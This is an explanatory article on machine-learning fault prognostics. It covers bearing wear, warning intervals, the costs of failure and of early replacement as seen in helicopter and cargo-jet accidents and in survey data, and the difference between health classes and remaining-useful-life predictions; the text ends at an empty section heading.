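# Machine-learning fault prognostics for industrial equipment: predicting failures, preventing harm and earning trust in operation

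## What fault prognostics does

Fault prognostics is the part of maintenance engineering that estimates how a machine component will continue to deteriorate and when it will fail. The usual output is the component's remaining useful life (RUL), which is the hours, cycles or distance left before it reaches a limit that engineers set in advance. With this estimate, maintenance planners can replace a part before it fails without wasting much of its working life. Much of the current research uses machine learning, in which a program learns from past records how sensor readings relate to wear. Older methods used equations written by engineers.

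The same ideas apply to jet engines, gearboxes, batteries and factory machines, but a single rolling bearing is enough to introduce them.

### One bearing, from first crack to seizure

A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn inside a fixed housing. It has an inner and an outer steel ring, balls or rollers that run between them, and a cage that keeps the balls apart. Every passing ball stresses the steel just below the surface of the track it runs on. According to *Bearing failures and their causes*, an older text from the bearing manufacturer SKF, after enough passes this stress opens cracks, which spread to the surface, and the balls rolling over them break away fragments of steel. Engineers call this flaking *spalling*. Dirt can also start it when a hard grain gets past a bad seal and a ball presses it into the track. The metal around the dent then begins to fatigue and flake.

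SKF's current handbook, *Bearing damage and failure analysis*, describes the damage in six steps. Slight wear comes first, then the first spall. The spalling spreads until ordinary vibration monitoring detects it, and later it makes enough noise and heat for someone beside the machine to notice. Then the inner ring fractures. Finally, the bearing fails catastrophically and damages the parts around it. It may seize, meaning its parts jam or weld together and the shaft can no longer turn.

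A bearing with its first spall has a *fault*, but the shaft still turns as it should. *Failure* comes when the bearing no longer does its job. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guide to Developing and Sustaining Preventive Maintenance Programmes* (2009), a manual for military aviation, defines a functional failure as an item's failure to do its normal actions "within specified limits". Someone has to set those limits to suit the machine, since a bearing too rough for a precision grinder might still be good enough for a conveyor.

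The limit has to be a number for a computer to use it, and this number is called the *failure threshold*. Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings*, used laboratory tests from Xi'an Jiaotong University that ended once the vibration passed ten times its normal maximum. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025) uses tests from the same laboratory and counts reaching the preset limit as machine failure. A model trained on these records therefore predicts the time until a bearing's vibration passes ten times its normal maximum, not the time until the bearing seizes.

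The time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure is the *warning interval*. Maintenance engineers call it the P-F interval, for potential to functional failure, and *Use P-F Intervals to Map, Avert Failures* (Apelgren, 2013) ranks it among both the most important and the most misunderstood concepts in the field. A bearing's warning interval depends on the method of detection as well as on the bearing itself. SKF's own sensitive vibration technique detects the first spall, standard vibration monitoring detects only more developed spalling, and a technician hears or feels the damage last, so the same bearing has at least three warning intervals. Background noise from the rest of the machine can also change these intervals. Speed matters even more. According to SKF, the time from first damage to an unserviceable bearing ranges from a few seconds at high speed to months in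 a large, slow machine.

### Three ways to maintain it

Reactive maintenance would leave this bearing alone until it failed. The owner would get the bearing's full life, but the failure could damage the rest of the machine. SKF points out that it can also be impossible to work out what caused a catastrophic failure.

Preventive maintenance would replace the bearing after a fixed number of running hours, whatever its condition. This works poorly because bearings of the same type can last for very different lengths of time. NASA's *RCM Guide*, a maintenance manual for the agency's facilities, describes a test in which thirty identical ball bearings ran to failure under standard procedures. Their lives varied so widely that NASA concludes no time-based schedule would be effective. An interval short enough to replace the shortest-lived bearing before it fails would also replace the longest-lived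 one with most of its life left.

By SKF's rough estimate, about 90 percent of all bearings in use outlive the machine around them, 9.5 percent are replaced early as a precaution, and 0.5 percent are replaced because they are damaged or have failed. There are therefore nineteen precautionary replacements for every damaged or failed bearing, though nobody knows how many of those nineteen would have failed if left in place.

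Predictive maintenance would let the bearing run while its vibration stays normal and schedule the replacement once measurements show a growing spall. Monitoring can detect the spall, but a planner who knows only that it exists can't tell whether the replacement can wait for the shutdown three weeks from now. Prognostics tries to predict when the bearing will fail.

Predictive maintenance is not always the right strategy. NASA still considers maintenance at fixed intervals appropriate where parts wear by abrasion, erosion or corrosion, or where failures clearly become more likely with age. A cheap part can run until it breaks if its failure harms nothing else.

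### Four questions about the same machine

Engineers distinguish four tasks: detection means finding out whether something is abnormal, diagnosis what is wrong, health assessment how bad it is, and prognosis how long is left before failure. These tasks need different evidence, although people often treat them as one. A small study by Ksoulos and colleagues illustrates the differences. It covers three bearings of one type, all run at 2,100 revolutions per minute under the same load. All three ended with a damaged outer ring, but one lasted 2 hours 3 minutes and the others 2 hours 38 minutes and 2 hours 41 minutes.

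To detect faults, the researchers combined vibration measurements into one number, a condition indicator, and calculated its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the first twenty minutes of each training bearing's run. They set the alarm level at the higher of the resulting μ + 3σ values and counted any bearing whose indicator rose above it as faulty. This step requires data from healthy running but no examples of failure.

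Diagnosis relies on how often a fault causes impacts. Each ball that rolls over a spall makes a small impact, at a rate set by the bearing's geometry and the shaft's speed. For an outer-ring defect in these bearings, the rate is 107.91 impacts per second, or about three per turn of the shaft. Diagnosis was easy here because the researchers knew which damage to expect and looked for its frequency. In a plant, nobody knows this in advance, and a wrong diagnosis can make the forecast inaccurate because different faults grow at different rates.

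Health assessment classed the bearing as healthy, degrading or critical. *A descriptive model of wear evolution in rolling bearings* uses finer divisions, splitting a bearing's life into running-in, steady state, defect initiation, defect propagation and damage growth. Prognosis predicted how many minutes the bearing had left. Unlike detection, this required records of other bearings that had run to failure.

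### From sensor to repair

The chain starts with an accelerometer, a vibration sensor, on the bearing housing. Once a minute it recorded 1.28 seconds of vibration, or 32,768 readings. Most of this vibration comes from the machine's ordinary running, so the next step is to reduce each recording to a few *features*, quantities that change with damage. Ksoulos and colleagues used the first recording of each run, when the bearing was presumably sound, to fit a formula that predicts each reading from those just before it. Subtracting the formula's predictions from later recordings removes much of the healthy vibration and makes traces of damage easier to see. From the remainder they took two features, the strength of the impacts near the outer-ring frequency and the spread of the values, and merged them into the condition indicator.

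They then used a hidden Markov model, which treats the bearing as passing through a series of states that nobody observes directly and infers the present state from the indicator. Fitting the model to past bearings gives the probability p of leaving each state in any given minute. The average stay in a state is 1/p minutes, so if p is 1/40, the average stay is 40 minutes. The predicted remaining life is the time left in the present state plus the time in the states still to come.

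In the simplest version, p stays the same however long the bearing has been in a state, so a bearing that has already spent half an hour there is still predicted to remain for another forty minutes. The prediction is constant until the state changes, and then it jumps. The researchers therefore also tried a version that accounts for the time already spent in the state, and its estimates changed at every update. Both versions gave a range meant to contain 95 percent of the probability.

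Developers divide the records for such a model into three groups. The model learns from the *training data*. Developers use separate *validation data* to choose between versions of the model. They hold back the *test data* until the end, to measure how the finished model performs on units that were not used to build it.

Ksoulos and colleagues had three bearings. They trained on two and tested on the third, which left none for validation. They describe the estimates as conservative while the test bearing was degrading and more accurate during its last forty minutes or so. However, they chose the frequency band for a filter using a recording from near the end of each bearing's life, including the test bearing's, and an operator would not yet have that recording for a running machine. A single test bearing is also weak evidence, and the researchers themselves place the method at the stage of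 laboratory validation.

Their study stops at the prediction, but in a plant a decision and a repair follow. A planner weighs the estimate against spare parts, crews and the next shutdown. A technician then replaces the bearing and, ideally, records the old one's condition so that the next model has better data. Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, describe much the same steps and object that recent work has concentrated on reducing prediction error, when the purpose of a prediction is to inform the decision that follows.

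In the bearing study, conventional signal processing handled the early steps, and machine learning then merged the features, sorted the readings into states and estimated the probabilities. A deep neural network can do more of these steps, forming its own features from the recordings and estimating remaining life directly. In the literature, Salinas-Camus and colleagues most often encountered the long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence of readings.

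### What makes a failure predictable

Fault prognostics works only if a part deteriorates gradually and a sensor can measure the deterioration. ReliaSoft's *On-Condition Maintenance Using P-F Interval or Failure Detection Threshold (FDT)* lists vibration, cracks, particles in the oil, temperature and noise among the possible signs. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) gives a favorable example, a test bearing whose cage came apart. Inspection afterward found six of the cage's ten rivets broken and three balls out of place. Such damage builds up progressively, which makes a warning before the final failure feasible.

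The trace also has to appear early enough to allow a repair. Suppose a bearing fault gives six weeks' warning and a technician takes readings every two weeks. In the worst case, the fault becomes detectable just after one reading and the next reading finds it two weeks later, which leaves four weeks to order the part and do the work. If the technician takes readings every two months, the bearing can appear healthy at one visit and fail before the next.

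Aircraft engineers apply the same reasoning to cracks in metal structures. The Ministry of Defence defines crack propagation life as the time a crack takes to grow from the first detectable size to the critical length, at which the part can no longer withstand 80 percent of its design ultimate load. Inspections have to take place within that period.

The signs of a gradual fault don't always grow steadily. In a well-known series of bearing tests at the University of Cincinnati, one test ran from 12 to 19 February 2004 and ended with a failed outer ring, according to *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026). *A procedure for assessing of machine health index data prediction quality* (2025) describes another bearing from the series, whose vibration rose with the first surface defect, fell as the rolling balls smoothed the defect's edges, and rose again when the damage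 spread. Someone who looked at the machine during the dip, or relied on a model that simply extended the latest trend, could have wrongly concluded that the bearing was recovering.

Other failures have no trend leading up to them. Last week's vibration records can't show that a jet engine will take in a bird, or that a single overload will snap an undamaged shaft tomorrow. More training data or a larger network won't help, because the readings hold no information about what is coming. A high-speed bearing that fails within seconds of the first damage is a borderline case. The damage does show in the readings, and an automatic shutdown might use them, but nobody can plan a repair in that time.

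### From overhaul intervals to learned models

According to NASA, statistical studies of airline records found that for many items the likelihood of failure did not rise with operating age, so any age limit on those items has little or no effect on their failure rate. Maintenance departments had long assumed that machines wear out with age and that more frequent overhauls must therefore mean fewer failures. In July 1968 a steering group for the Boeing 747 published the first method that used decision diagrams to determine which scheduled tasks a new aircraft needed, and a refined version followed in 1970.

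That work led to *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report for the US Department of Defense that reduced scheduled maintenance to four kinds of task. Mechanics can inspect an item for signs of a coming failure, rework it before a certain age, discard it before a certain age, or check it for failures the crew has not noticed. Prognostics grew out of the first of these.

Inspecting equipment for early signs of failure became much cheaper in the 1980s and 1990s, when affordable microprocessors let ordinary plants measure its condition. In many places, vibration monitoring replaced fixed schedules for deciding when to do maintenance. Researchers then added machine learning to the monitoring. By 2012 they were applying hidden Markov models to bearings, and the more recent papers that Ksoulos and colleagues survey use deep networks, including some with the transformer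 design used in language models. These networks need a lot of data, and their developers have mostly tested them on the same bearing that supplied the training data.

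## What failures, downtime and early maintenance cost

Prognostics is worth paying for only if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. A part that fails in service can kill people and wreck the machine around it. An unexpected stop reduces output, and replacing a part too soon wastes money and creates another opportunity for maintenance error. The evidence on these harms is uneven. Accident investigators can trace a fatal crack almost hour by hour, while a national estimate of what maintenance problems cost American factories is based on 71 questionnaires.

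### Two gearboxes over the North Sea

On 1 April 2009 the main rotor came off a Super Puma helicopter flying from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, both pilots and all 14 passengers died. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the crash to a single gear in the main rotor gearbox, which converts the engines' fast rotation into the rotor's slow rotation (*Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL*, 2011).

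The gear that failed was one of eight *planet gears* that circle inside a toothed ring. Each planet gear runs on its own bearing, and the inside of the gear is also the bearing's outer track. A crack that starts in the track can therefore grow outward through the gear, as one did on G-REDL. The gear broke up, a piece of it jammed between the other gears and the ring, and the gearbox case ruptured.

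Two systems monitored this gearbox. Magnetic *chip detectors* sat in the oil to catch steel particles from worn parts. A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) measured vibration and logged a warning whenever a chip detector sensed a particle.

On 24 March, eight days before the crash, HUMS logged 667 warnings from the chip detector beside the planet gears. Nobody saw them, because the helicopter's data card had not closed down properly and the computer on the ground displayed no alert. According to the full report (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), an alert appeared the next morning, after the helicopter had left on its second round of flights. When it returned, a first check of the detectors found nothing. The next download showed 94 more warnings, so an engineer looked again and found a particle 2.88 mm long and 0.8 mm wide. The operator started planning to replace the gearbox.

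By evening it had cancelled the plan. The engineer was not surprised by the particle, because mechanics had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and that job often left particles in the gearbox. The vibration data also showed an abnormal trend in a different gear, so the engineers telephoned the manufacturer for advice. After the call, the manufacturer's specialist believed that several small particles had been found in another part of the gearbox and that the engineers had already completed the checks in the manual. An email at 17:23 told the engineers to examine the debris and said the helicopter could fly the next morning if they found nothing abnormal. They thought the particle was a flake of silver or cadmium plating, which the manual classed as unimportant. It had actually come from the bearing track of the gear that later broke.

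The manual also called for removing the planet gear module and checking a ring of magnets inside it for more debris, but nobody did this. The manufacturer later established that the abnormal vibration trend was an error in the ground computer, unrelated to the gears.

For the next week, engineers inspected the detectors each time the helicopter returned to Aberdeen and found no more particles. The vibration data showed no unusual trend in the planet gears either. HUMS logged its next chip warning three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but this model had no cockpit alert for that detector. The co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable seconds before the pilots received their first warning.

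The operator found the particle 36 flying hours before the crash, early enough to change the gearbox, which it had already planned to do. In the terms of the bearing example, the fault was detected but misdiagnosed. The engineers had concluded that the particle was harmless plating, so a forecast of remaining life would not have helped them.

After the accident the manufacturer removed the ring of magnets, which had been keeping debris away from other detectors, and introduced stricter inspections and clearer instructions for identifying particles. Both the manufacturer and the European regulator considered these measures sufficient. On 29 April 2016, a newer model of Super Puma, LN-OJF, lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people on board died. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway*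 (2018) again traced the accident to fatigue in a planet gear.

This time there was no warning. The crack began at a tiny pit in the bearing track and grew beneath the surface, so it shed little metal before it turned toward the gear teeth. Three spalls had released flakes with a total area of 28 mm², but the detectors caught none of them. The Accident Investigation Board Norway put the system's detection efficiency at 12 percent for particles from that part of the gearbox. If each particle's chance of being caught were independent, the chance of catching at least one of three would be only 32 percent. The vibration data showed no rising trend, and the Board concluded that HUMS as designed could not detect this kind of fracture. A remaining-life model using those readings would have had no evidence of the crack.

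The gearbox had run 1,340 hours since new, well below the planet gears' operating limit of 4,400 hours when the helicopter was certified, so an age limit did not protect anyone either. Certification was based on the assumption that fatigue in the bearing track would cause spalling and that someone would detect it before the gear failed. A similar accident to an older Puma in 1980 partly supported this assumption, because large quantities of debris had collected for weeks beforehand. However, G-REDL produced only one known particle, and LN-OJF produced none.

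The manufacturer, by then called Airbus Helicopters, responded with a shorter life limit and a magnetic plug that catches about 50 percent of particles. It also withdrew the bearings of one of its two suppliers. It estimated that, with these measures, a planet gear would fail from undetected fatigue 4.3 times in a billion flight hours. The Norwegian investigators disputed the figure because the calculation included service experience from an older model with nine planet gears. The bearings in that model probably give earlier warning because they spall on the inner track first. Without that model, the estimate rises to 28 per billion. The investigators also questioned relying on people to find and correctly interpret metal particles a few square millimetres in size to prevent a critical failure.

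### An engine mount that cracked before its inspection

Sensors might have caught the gearbox failures, but inspectors check many structural parts only on a fixed schedule. On 4 November 2025 the left engine of UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo jet, tore away from the wing during takeoff at Louisville, Kentucky. The three crew members and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later.

The engine hangs from a pylon, and two metal lugs at the rear of the pylon hold a bearing that joins the pylon to the wing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, both lugs had broken and contained fatigue cracks. The aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles, each consisting of one takeoff and landing. The special detailed inspection intended to detect such fatigue was not due until 29,200 cycles, more than 8,000 later.

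Mechanics last inspected the mount visually in October 2021, and they lubricated the pylon bearings 17 days before the crash. In January 2026 the NTSB reported in its *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* that the bearing's outer ring had split in two. Fatigue cracks had started around the ring's entire circumference and covered about 75 percent of the broken surface. Boeing had written to airlines in 2011 about four earlier failures of the same type of ring on three aircraft. It advised them to check whether the ring was sticking out of the lugs, but concluded that a broken ring would not endanger a flight.

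ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports that Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to extend the inspection interval from 19,900 cycles to 29,260 (the NTSB's figure differs slightly), so that airlines could combine major tasks and keep aircraft out of service for less time. Under the old interval, an inspection would have come due about 1,100 cycles before the crash. The extension removed that chance to find the cracks, although nobody knows when they began, so the inspection might not have found them. Boeing and FAA officials have since acknowledged that they misunderstood what a failed bearing could do to the lugs.

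Lee (2026), in *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*, reports that UPS checked its 26 other MD-11s after the crash and found the ring out of position on three. In July 2026 ABC News expected the NTSB's final report late in the year or early in 2027, so the account of the cause may still change. The documents already support the narrower point that an inspection interval can be too long, even when the airline meets it, if the people who set it have misjudged how fast a part can crack or what happens when it does. Using a prediction to postpone an inspection carries the same risk.

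### What stopped machines cost

Most failures in a factory hurt nobody, but they do stop production. *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, by Thomas and Weiss of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimates that maintenance and the losses associated with it cost American manufacturers $222.0 billion a year in 2016 dollars. The researchers asked maintenance managers about costs, downtime, defects and lost sales, and received 85 responses, of which 71 were usable.

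Thomas and Weiss estimated national costs from 71 plants by dividing the plants' reported costs by the value of the goods they shipped, then multiplying by national shipments. If the plants in one group lost $2 million in sales for every $100 million they shipped, and all such plants in the country shipped $500 billion, the national loss for that group would be $10 billion. The result depends on how the plants are grouped, so Thomas and Weiss used five versions of the calculation, with groups based on industry, size, both or neither.

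They then ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs to see how much the result changes. Each of the 10,000 runs picked one of the five versions, used a random 75 percent of the responses, and varied the adjustment for inflation by up to 20 percent either way. The total ranged from $87.1 billion to $470.6 billion, with a median of $211.8 billion. This range omits an important uncertainty, which is that managers who responded may differ from those who didn't. The researchers had distributed the survey by mail, email, newsletters and presentations, and repeatedly sampling the same 71 responses cannot correct for differences in who chose to answer.

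The $222.0 billion covers more than breakdowns. It includes $81.6 billion of direct maintenance spending, much of which any factory would need. Unplanned downtime, meaning idle labor, buildings, machines and energy, accounts for only $18.4 billion. The largest item is $105.0 billion in lost sales. A lost sale is a real loss for a single company, but the customer may buy from another American factory instead, so adding up every company's lost sales probably overstates the loss to the country.

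Thomas and Weiss also compared plants by how they did maintenance. They put the half that relied most on reactive maintenance in one group and split the rest by how much they used predictive maintenance. The groups' averages were as follows.

| Thomas and Weiss: average per group | Most reactive half | Others, more preventive | Others, more predictive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Downtime, share of planned production time | 10.38% | 5.34% | 4.35% |
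| Direct maintenance cost per $100 shipped | $1.60 | $1.40 | $4.30 |
| Defect rate | 2.03% | 0.75% | 0.09% |
| Sales lost to maintenance delays | 3.30% | 0.55% | 1.17% |

The less reactive half of the plants had 52.7 percent less unplanned downtime than the more reactive half. Within the less reactive half, plants that favored prediction had 18.5 percent less than those that favored fixed schedules, and this difference associated with prediction is about one percentage point of production time. The 52.7 percent figure mostly reflects the gap between preventive and reactive maintenance, since plants that relied on preventive maintenance already had 48.5 percent less downtime than the reactive group.

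Even that one-percentage-point difference may have nothing to do with prediction. If all 71 plants entered the comparison, each of the two smaller groups had about 18. Average downtime in the simulation ranged from 1.37 to 7.00 percent for the predictive group and from 2.03 to 8.33 percent for the preventive group, so the ranges largely overlap. The groups also contained different plants. A plant that can afford sensors and analysts may also have newer machines, better-trained operators and more spare parts, any of which would reduce downtime. Low downtime could also lead to prediction, since a plant with few emergencies has time to set up a monitoring program.

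The other rows show the same difficulty. Plants that favored prediction spent three times as much on maintenance for each dollar of goods and lost about twice as large a share of sales to delays. Thomas and Weiss suggest that companies may adopt prediction because their customers are especially sensitive to late or faulty goods, and do not conclude that prediction causes delays. That is reasonable, but such differences between companies could also explain the figures that favor prediction. Thomas and Weiss call the comparisons "anecdotal evidence" and ask for more research.

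A better study would follow the same machines before and after a plant introduced prediction, alongside similar machines that kept their old maintenance schedule. Ideally, the plant would choose at random which machines got the new system first. The study would also have to define failure beforehand. Thomas and Weiss point out that a plant with good monitoring may record a failure as soon as quality slips, while another records one only when the machine stops.

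### The cost of acting too early

Even when failures are expensive, replacing parts well before they can fail is often not the safe choice. The classic evidence comes from a 1978 report by Nowlan and Heap of United Airlines. For each type of aircraft component, they estimated the probability that a unit that had survived to a given age would fail in the next short period. The plots of this probability against age fell into six patterns.

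| Pattern | How the chance of failure changes with age | Share of items |
|---|---|---:|
| A | High when new, then steady, then rising at the end (the "bathtub" curve) | 4% |
| B | Steady or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
| C | Rising gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low when new, rising quickly to a steady level | 7% |
| E | Steady throughout | 14% |
| F | High when new, then falling to a steady or very slowly rising level | 68% |

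Only the 11 percent of items that follow patterns A, B and C age in a way that could make an age limit useful. Most of the other items gain nothing from replacement at a set age. A new unit is as likely to fail as an old one under pattern E, and more likely under pattern F. Under pattern D, a new unit is less likely to fail at first, but this advantage soon disappears.

Suppose a part follows pattern E and has a 1 percent chance of failing in any 100 hours of operation. A unit that has run for 5,000 hours is no more likely to fail in the next 100 than a new one, so replacing it costs money without reducing the risk of failure. Now suppose the part follows pattern F, with a 3 percent chance of failing in its first 100 hours and a 1 percent chance in each 100 after that. Among a hundred units that have passed their first 100 hours, about 10 will fail over the next 1,000. If mechanics replace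 all hundred with new ones, about 12 will fail over the same period.

New units fail more often because some have manufacturing defects that show up in the first hours of use and others were installed incorrectly.

These percentages describe airline components of the 1960s and 1970s and may not hold for pumps or conveyors. Individual parts can also deteriorate even when the failure rate across a fleet is steady. The cracks in LN-OJF's planet gear must have grown within its last 260 flight hours, but another gear might start to crack much earlier or later, or never. The condition of such a part may be a good predictor of when it will fail, even though its age is a poor one.

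Opening up a machine can also damage a part that was working. In 1979 American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, lost its left engine and pylon on takeoff from Chicago and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. Mechanics had used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon together so they could replace bearings in the mount, and had cracked the structure that held the pylon to the wing. The MD-11, the model in the UPS crash, was developed from the DC-10. The NTSB examined the top flange of the UPS plane's engine mount for earlier damage and found none. The right maintenance interval is hard to choose because, according to ABC News, mechanics can't easily spot trouble in the MD-11 bearing without removing the engine, and removing it risks the kind of damage that occurred in 1979.

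Maintenance can also hide a real fault. The rotor head replacement on G-REDL may have been done well, but engineers knew from other helicopters that this work left particles behind, so the particle from the cracked gear looked normal to them. After the Norwegian accident, operators had to inspect the chip detectors every 10 flight hours instead of every 50, and the oil filter every 10 instead of every 400. They later had to inspect the oil cooler too, because it was found to be trapping the largest pieces of debris before they reached the filter. The Accident Investigation Board Norway accepted that the new measures probably reduced the risk, but warned that the extra work increased the potential for mistakes.

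The most visible loss from early replacement is the part's remaining life. If an owner replaces a part at 3,000 hours that would have lasted 5,000, they lose 40 percent of its life and pay two-thirds more for each hour of use. Early replacement may still be worthwhile if a failure would be catastrophic. The trade-off depends on the machine and on how certain the prediction is.

A company that pays to take parts out of service early but doesn't analyze them afterward also loses what it could have learned from them. Fewer than 10 percent of the Super Puma's planet gears reached their intended operating time, because inspectors rejected the rest earlier for dents, corrosion, pitting and other signs of deterioration. Airbus Helicopters did not systematically analyze the rejected gears, and it did not cut open any of those scrapped at overhaul. The Accident Investigation Board Norway therefore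 could not tell whether any of them had contained hidden cracks like the one that brought down LN-OJF.

Sometimes a mechanic responds to an alarm by removing a unit, but the workshop tests it and finds that it works. The aviation industry calls this *no fault found*. The owner has still paid for the labor, the transport, the test and the spare unit, and the machine may have stood idle. The alarm may have been false, or the mechanic may have removed the wrong unit and left the fault in the machine. The fault may also appear only under the heat and vibration of normal operation, in which case the workshop sends a defective unit back into service.

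A predictor can reduce such removals, but it can also add to them through false alarms, which take up attention as well. On G-REDL, the vibration trend that turned out to be a computer error helped convince the engineers that they had a complicated problem, and it prompted the telephone call in which the misunderstanding arose.

An operator can tell whether an alarm was right only if someone dismantles the removed part and reports what they find. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch found no formal requirement for this when a HUMS alert led to a removal, and recommended that operators receive detailed reports on the condition of such parts. Without these reports, an operator knows how many parts it replaced because of alerts, but not how many of them were about to fail.

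### The record in the US military

The US Department of Defense spends about $90 billion a year maintaining its weapon systems and has been trying to introduce predictive maintenance for more than two decades. It issued an interim policy in 2002, and in 2007 it told the military services to fund predictive maintenance and begin using it wherever it was technically feasible and beneficial.

Fifteen years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the services had made limited progress until recently. They were running pilot programs on some weapon systems but did not regularly replace parts based on predictions. One practical obstacle was that units generally ordered a part after the old one had broken, and the services were only beginning to let them order ahead of need.

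Army and Navy officials told the auditors that predictive maintenance had possibly prevented accidents on aircraft including the AH-64 Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 Super Hornet fighter. They can't be certain because once a mechanic removes a suspect part, nobody can observe whether it would have failed on the next flight. Examining the part can make the claim much stronger, for example by finding a deep crack, but it can seldom show how many hours were left. A list of successes also leaves out unnecessary removals and failures that came without warning, so it can't show how often the predictions were right.

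The services could not fill this gap because they generally had no metrics for evaluating the results. Officials acknowledged that their examples came from limited experience. GAO made 16 recommendations, four each for the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force. Its latest status notes, from January 2026, list nine as implemented and seven as open.

| GAO recommendation | Implemented | Open |
|---|---:|---:|
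| Put one body in charge | 4 | 0 |
| Write an implementation plan with milestones | 3 | 1 |
| Set measurable goals and metrics | 1 | 3 |
| Monitor and report the results | 1 | 3 |

All four services have put someone in charge, and all but the Marine Corps have a plan that satisfies GAO. Only the Navy has both chosen its metrics and begun to monitor them. It tracks scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the mean time between failures, and its guidance has called for annual reporting since April 2025. These measures can show whether aircraft break down less often after a program begins. To attribute the change to prediction, the Navy would still need to compare them with similar aircraft maintained without it. Thomas and Weiss's factory data could not show the effect of prediction for the same reason.

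The Army has said it may develop its metrics in 2027. The Air Force expected to finish its own by December 2025 but had not sent GAO an update by January 2026.

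## Choosing between a health class and a time to failure

An operator who decides that prediction is worth paying for must also choose what the model should predict. Some models sort machines into a few classes, such as healthy and critical, while others estimate the hours left before failure. These outputs support different decisions, and a maintenance manager needs different evidence before trusting each, though papers often treat them as two versions of the same task.

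### Five possible outputs

Let t be the present time and T the time when the part fails. The table defines the five common outputs and gives values for an imaginary pump.

| Output | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Health class | One of a few ordered labels for condition at time t | Degrading |
| Health index | A number D(t) for condition at time t, from 0 (new) to 1 (failed) | 0.6 |
| Failure within a fixed horizon h | The probability that T is no later than t + h | 12% within 30 days |
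| Remaining useful life (RUL) | T − t, where T is the first time D reaches 1 | 85 days |
| Survival curve | The probability that T is later than t + h, for every h | 99% at 10 days, 88% at 30, 50% at 90 |

The scale from 0 to 1, with the failure threshold at 1, comes from *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (Le and Nguyen, 2026). The word "first" in the definition of RUL matters because some signals cross a limit and come back. For example, the vibration of one of the Cincinnati bearings dipped partway through its deterioration. If the limit had been just below the first peak, the bearing would have counted as failed at that point, even though its vibration later returned to an acceptable level.

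Nobody knows T in advance, so a model can only estimate it. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) defines RUL as the expected time until the part first reaches a failed state, given the sensor readings so far. Its method also predicts the probability of each *failure mode*, or way of failing. A gearbox with 200 hours left needs a different spare depending on whether a bearing or a gear tooth is going to fail.

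The survival curve is the most informative of the five. If S(h) is the probability that the part still works h hours from now, the probability of failure within h hours is 1 − S(h). The expected RUL, counted in whole hours, is S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + ….

The expected RUL is not enough to reconstruct the curve. Suppose one pump will certainly fail in 100 hours, while another has a 10 percent chance of failing in 10 hours and will otherwise last 110. The second pump's expected RUL is also 100 hours (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 110), but it is the only one that might fail today. Even so, *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) found that most researchers predict RUL and only a few estimate the probability that a machine will get through a given period.

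### The same health, different lives

A health index shows how far deterioration has gone. Estimating remaining useful life (RUL) from it also requires predicting how fast the rest of the deterioration will happen, which depends on the kind of damage. For crack growth, Le and Nguyen model damage as D = τ^β, where τ is the fraction of the part's life already used and β is greater than 1, so damage starts slowly and speeds up. For thermal fatigue and chemical aging, they use D = (1 − e^(−ατ)) / (1 − e^(−α)), which rises quickly and then levels off.

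Suppose three parts have each run for 1,000 hours and reached an index of 0.5. An inspector who judged them by the index would put all three in the same health class, but their remaining lives depend on how each one deteriorates. If the first deteriorates at a constant rate, it has used half its life and has 1,000 hours left. If the second follows the crack-growth formula with β = 2, it has used 71 percent of its life and has about 410 hours left. If the third follows the other formula with α = 3, it has used 21 percent and has about 3,650 hours left.

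Batteries have the same problem. A battery's *state of health* is its present capacity divided by its original capacity, and engineers often set the end of its life at 80 percent. Someone has to decide what counts as the original capacity. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) uses the capacity measured on the second charge-discharge cycle, because the data from the first are unreliable. The cells in that study have a nominal capacity of 1.1 ampere-hours. If a cell delivered 1.07 ampere-hours on its second cycle and delivers 0.99 now, its state of health is 92.5 percent relative to the measured capacity but 90 percent relative to the nominal one.

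The replacement date also depends on how people will use the battery, so neither percentage is enough to predict it. If a cell has 300 cycles left, a delivery scooter that uses one cycle a day will wear it out in about ten months. A vehicle that uses one cycle a week would take almost six years, and by then aging while idle would matter too.

Future use can also change the number of cycles left. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A method to prolong lithium-ion battery life during the full life cycle*, waited until cells had lost a set amount of capacity, then raised the voltage at which discharging stops to 3 volts. This lengthened cycle life by 16.7 to 38.1 percent across three types of battery. Changing the setting did not restore any lost capacity, so state of health was the same just before and just after, but the cells had more cycles left. (Each discharge also stops sooner, so the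 gain in total energy delivered may be smaller.)

Health therefore describes the part's condition today, while RUL is a forecast that assumes a certain load, environment and level of maintenance. The imaginary pump has 85 days left only if it keeps doing its present work and nobody repairs it. A prediction of "85 days" is incomplete without those conditions.

### What an inspector can check

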